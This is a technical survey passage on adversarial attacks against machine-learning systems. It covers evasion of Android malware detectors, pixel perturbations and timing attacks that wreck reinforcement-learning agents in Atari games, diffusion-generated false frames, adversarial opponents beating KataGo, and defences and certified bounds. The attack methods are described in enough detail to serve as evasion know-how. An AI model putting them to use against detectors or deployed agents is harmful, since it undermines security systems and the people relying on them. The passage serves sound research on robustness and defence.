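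Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, describe the winner of the feature-space track. DeepTrust passes each app through a series of networks that have had different kinds of training, including adversarial training. The first network to meet a preset condition, such as a high enough malware score, decides the result. An attacker who sees only the final score can't tell which network produced it. The table shows the share of malware that three of the detectors caught:

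| Detector | Unaltered | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Even the winner missed four out of five malicious apps at the highest setting. But it caught 77.7% of altered real apps, compared with 35.8% for the best official entrant, although it wasn't officially entered in that track. In the track on changes over time, the original DREBIN detector came first and DeepTrust a close second, so the detector that best resists attack isn't necessarily the one that stays most accurate over time.

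DeepTrust's scores may overstate its robustness. The competition's attacks worked by trial and error, using the detector's score to decide which changes to keep, and Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues designed DeepTrust to hinder that kind of search. Adversarial examples made on a different model, like those that defeated distillation, might evade it more often. DroidBreaker evaded DREBIN and Sec-SVM in at least 95% of attempts on apps from the competition's data, but Scano and colleagues didn't test it on DeepTrust.

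Most research on evasion still takes place in feature space, according to *REPLICANT* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to find changes that work on real apps. Few studies examine a detector as part of a larger security system, but *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) does so for Gmail's malware scanning. Gmail relies in part on a single neural network to identify file types, and changing a few bytes of a file can make that network get the type wrong.

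## Can tiny changes to what a trained agent sees ruin its play?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent gradually learns by trial and error to collect more reward. It observes its surroundings, acts, and sometimes receives a reward. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, is in this case a neural network.

An image classifier learns from a fixed set of pictures, but an agent's own moves determine what it sees during training. Huang and colleagues thought two agents trained on the same game might therefore rely on quite different features. If so, some agents might resist attack, and adversarial examples made for one might not fool another.

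They compared three training methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates how much future reward each action would bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) directly adjusts the action probabilities after batches of complete games and limits how far each update can move them. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) runs many copies of the agent in parallel and evaluates their actions using a second output, called the value, which estimates the reward still to come.

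### An attack without a correct answer

Huang and colleagues have no correct labels for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), so they use the agent's preferred action instead, which assumes that the agent plays well. Suppose an agent playing Pong gives "up" a probability of 0.7, "down" 0.2 and "stay" 0.1. The error is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, and the attack changes the pixels to raise it. This lowers the probability of "up", which may help the agent if "up" was a bad move.

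A DQN agent always takes its top-rated action, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere, as with a classifier that reports only its top label. To get a useful gradient, the team converts the estimates Q into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(b)), where the sum runs over all actions b

Estimates of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, for example, become probabilities of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, which shift smoothly as the pixels change. The attacker uses these probabilities only to compute the perturbation. During play, the agent still takes the action with the highest estimate.

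### Three ways to spend the same budget

The network receives the last four screen images in greyscale, each reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. That makes 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. Huang and colleagues tested three limits on the perturbation, all scaled by the same ε. With ε = 0.001, they work as follows:

- **Max norm:** the attacker may move every number by 0.001.
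- **Sum of all changes (ℓ1 norm):** she has a total of 0.001 × 28,224, or about 28, to spend as she likes. She spends it on the inputs with the steepest gradients and can move about 28 of them across their full range.
- **Square root of the summed squares (ℓ2 norm):** her limit is 0.001 × √28,224 = 0.168. She changes each input in proportion to its gradient, so influential pixels move furthest.

In one frame of Pong, a max-norm change too small to see made a DQN agent miss the ball. Under an ℓ1 limit, the best perturbation added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent lost the point again.

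### Results on four Atari games

The team trained five policies for each combination of method and game, using Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best, and averaged each result over ten games. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, had only one policy that qualified.

The attack lowered scores in every game and for every training method. In many cases, a max-norm change of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially to max-norm changes on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but Huang and colleagues don't explain why. For the same ε, the ℓ1 attack lowered scores the most.

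Adversarial examples also transferred between policies. Those made on another policy trained by the same method did less damage than a direct attack, and those made on a policy trained by a different method did even less. But even these lowered scores significantly in most games, particularly at larger values of ε. With the ℓ1 limit, they were usually almost as harmful as a direct attack. So the features the agents had learned were not different enough to protect them.

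The damage done by a change of 0.001 is the most striking result but also the least practical. An 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart, so rounding removes a change this small. An attacker couldn't make the change on the screen or in front of a camera, and would have to alter the numbers after the software has processed the image. Anyone with that much access could probably replace the whole image or the agent's chosen action. The result is therefore better evidence of how sensitive these networks are than of a likely attack. The ℓ1 attack doesn't have this rounding problem, because it makes large changes to a few pixels. Huang and colleagues suggest that paint on a road might mislead a self-driving car in a similar way, but they didn't test any physical attack.

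The experiments have other limits. The attack alters the input to every decision and tries to spoil each action without planning ahead. The team tested no defences and didn't compare the attack with random noise.

### Choosing the moment, and the first defences

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, compared FGSM with random noise at about the same time, using an A3C agent playing Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel did little harm. Noise of up to 0.05 badly hurt the agent's play, but FGSM needed only 0.001 to do the same.

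They also found that timing matters. Altering every tenth frame, about 125 frames per game, had little effect. The attack was much more effective when they altered about 120 frames in which the agent's own value estimate indicated that it was likely to score soon. An attacker can also save computation by computing a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between, which worked as well as computing one for each frame.

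Kos and Song then trained the agent further on noisy or FGSM-altered frames. It became resistant to FGSM, even when the changes were larger than those used in training. But they tested only FGSM, and Goodfellow and Papernot had warned that image classifiers trained against one-step attacks usually fail against slower ones. Plots of the agent's choices around one frame also showed that small changes could still switch its action.

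Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, used a second network to predict the current game frame from earlier frames and actions. The policy processes both the predicted and the observed frame. If the two sets of action probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the system flags an attack and acts on the predicted frame.

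On five Atari games, this defence detected attacks better than three methods that examine one image at a time, and it kept scores high even when many frames were under attack. But the attacker in these tests didn't know about the defence, and Lin and colleagues left open how well it would work against one who did. It also needs an accurate prediction of the next frame, which is much harder to make for a street scene than for Pong.

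### Does robustness cost performance?

Huan Zhang and colleagues gave the problem a formal model in 2020. At each step the true state of the game is s, but the attacker shows the agent an altered state ν(s) from a permitted set around s. The agent chooses its action from ν(s), while the game continues from s. If V is the expected total reward, π the policy and ν the attacker's rule, the defender wants

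max over π of min over ν of V(s)

This attacker plans for the whole game, unlike the one in the 2017 study. Zhang and colleagues showed that there may be no single policy that is best from every state under such an attack. Later theoretical work showed that an optimal robust policy does exist if the attacker may make only changes that leave the best action the same, and that this policy is also the best one when nobody attacks.

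In practice, training a robust agent is still difficult. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained four simulated robots to move, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler successor to TRPO. They compared ordinary training, training against the strongest attacker they could compute, and their own method, BARPO. The table shows each robot's score without an attack, followed by its lowest average score under six attacks:

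| Robot | Ordinary training | Strongest attacker | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 → 79 | 2,101 → 1,001 | 3,684 → 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 → 336 | 2,095 → 1,270 | 4,732 → 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 → −213 | 1,412 → 1,079 | 4,837 → 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 → −3,107 | 1,709 → 1,648 | 5,024 → 2,825 |

Training against the strongest attacker protected the robots but lowered their normal score by between a third and nearly three-quarters. Li and colleagues attribute this to constant heavy attack during training, which leaves many policies stuck at a mediocre level where no small adjustment improves them. BARPO combines ordinary training with a milder attacker, which tries to change the agent's action probabilities as much as possible instead of minimising its total score. It recovers most of the lost performance, but the worst attack still reduces the score by between a third and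 two-thirds. On Hopper it barely beats an older method, which scored 1,286 under its worst attack.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) also weaken the training attacker in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, but by a different amount in each situation. Suppose an agent could earn 100 points from its current position without an attack and none under the worst attack. If the parameter α is set to 0.3, the attack must leave the agent able to earn at least 30 points. An agent crossing a narrow bridge, where one wrong step is fatal, therefore faces weaker attacks than one in an open field. They report that moderate values of α give better results than attacks of a fixed strength.

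### Defences that do more harm than the attack

Until recently, most research groups wrote their own attacks and scoring rules, which made results hard to compare. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) offer a shared library and use it to test 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence on a lunar-landing game and a motorway-driving simulator. The agents receive 8 or 25 numbers instead of images. A score of 1 means the agent performs as well as it would without attack or defence.

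In the landing game, FGSM lowered a DQN agent's score to 0.79. Papernot's saliency-map attack, which changed only two numbers at a time, lowered it to 0.92. A defence meant to detect and replace altered observations lowered the score under FGSM much further, to −2.02. Averaging the last three observations worked better, raising a soft actor-critic (SAC) agent's score under a multi-step attack from 0.59 to 0.75.

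In Mohan and colleagues' motorway tests, attacks barely affected the SAC agent, but averaging cut its score to about 0.54. This contradicts their conclusion that averaging performs consistently well. The PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 on the motorway under every attack and defence. It may drive the same way whatever it observes, in which case the score isn't evidence of robustness.

### Agents that predict what happens next

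Some newer agents have a world model, a network that keeps a running summary of the situation and predicts how it will develop. A misleading image can corrupt this summary and affect later decisions. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four such agents, all variants of Dreamer, on 20 simulated robotics and control tasks. They averaged each agent's score over a range of perturbation sizes, with 1 as the maximum.

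On the ten control tasks, Dreamer scored 0.80 with random noise and 0.40 under an attack on its world model's predictions. That attack was one of the weaker ones. It did the most damage in 4 of 80 pairings of agent and task, while attacks that lowered the agent's value estimate did the most damage in 32.

Timing mattered here as well. On four of the tasks, the attack on predictions left Dreamer with these scores:

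| Frames attacked | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.59 |
| First half of the episode | 0.75 |
| Second half | 0.80 |
| Every second frame | 0.80 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.95 |

Early attacks do more harm than late ones, probably because the corrupted summary persists after the attack stops. A few clean frames between altered ones seem to correct it, which fits Kos and Song's finding that altering every tenth frame of Pong had little effect.

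The perturbations in the timing tests ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 per pixel. Even the smallest was forty times the 0.001 that Huang and colleagues highlighted, and all the perturbations were large enough to survive storage as an 8-bit image. JPEG compression and smoothing removed part of the damage, but much less when the attacker accounted for them. On one task, adversarial examples made on one Dreamer variant also transferred strongly to the other three.

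### Changing what the picture shows

The best current defences hold up well against small pixel changes. One of them, DP-DQN, uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to reconstruct the true screen before the agent acts. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on Freeway, a game about a chicken crossing a busy road. An undefended agent scores about 34 without an attack. The defended agent scored 30.0 under a multi-step attack that changed each pixel by up to 1/255, and 29.0 when the limit was raised to 15/255.

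Sun and colleagues then attacked with a diffusion model, which generates believable screens that show something false, such as a crossing without the pedestrian who is really there. One version of the attack stays close to the real scene, and it cut the defended agent's score to 21.8. The other shows the agent a consistent but imaginary sequence of events, and it cut the score to 10.6. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, both versions brought an agent with the same defence close to the minimum score.

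The second version needs near-total control of what the agent sees, and a single true frame could expose it. Even when Sun and colleagues limit it to "attacking" a quarter of the steps, it still supplies invented frames during the rest, so the results at that setting make it seem to need less interference than it does.

These attacks also fit the idea of an adversarial example only loosely, because the agent may be making a sensible decision from false information, just as a driver who sees an empty crossing is right to keep going. A better policy alone can't fix that, and the agent would need another source of information, such as a second sensor.

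### Opponents as attackers

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five possible targets for an attack: observations, the environment, rewards, actions and the policy itself. In a two-player game, the attacker can be the opponent and doesn't need to tamper with anything. Gleave and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents that beat simulated humanoid robots by moving strangely, without playing the game well.

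In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. Their adversarial opponent won more than 97% of games by getting KataGo to make serious blunders. Human experts learned to use the same trick, and training KataGo against the attack didn't remove the weakness. Every move was legal and every board position accurate, so a defence based on detecting altered inputs would not have caught the attack.

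### Guaranteed minimum scores

Testing can show only that an agent withstood the attacks someone tried. A certificate gives a minimum average score that holds, with high probability, for every attack within a stated limit. Earlier methods certify either that a small change can't alter the agent's next action or that the agent's total reward won't fall below some level.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend the second kind. The agent adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each observation. If the attacker shifts an observation by at most ε in total, the noisy versions of the original and the altered observation overlap. The probability of any outcome can then change by at most

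2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Take σ = 0.05, as in their lunar-landing test, and ε = 0.05. The formula gives 0.38. If scores run from 0 to 100 and the agent averages 80, an attack can't lower the average by more than 38 points, so 42 is guaranteed. With ε = 0.2, the formula gives 0.95 and the guarantee disappears. The full method uses the whole distribution of scores, which can give a better guarantee than this simple calculation.

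Li, Panda and Xiang found that agents trained to avoid risk, accepting a lower average score for less variation, generally had higher guaranteed scores, but that too much caution lowered the guarantee again.

Their limit ε covers the whole game, and they assume that the attacker uses all of it on the first observation. They tested limits below 1 on simple tasks such as landing a spacecraft or balancing a pole. The attack on Atari agents is much larger by this measure. A change of 0.001 to each of 28,224 inputs has an ℓ2 size of 0.168 for one decision and about 5.3 over 1,000 decisions.
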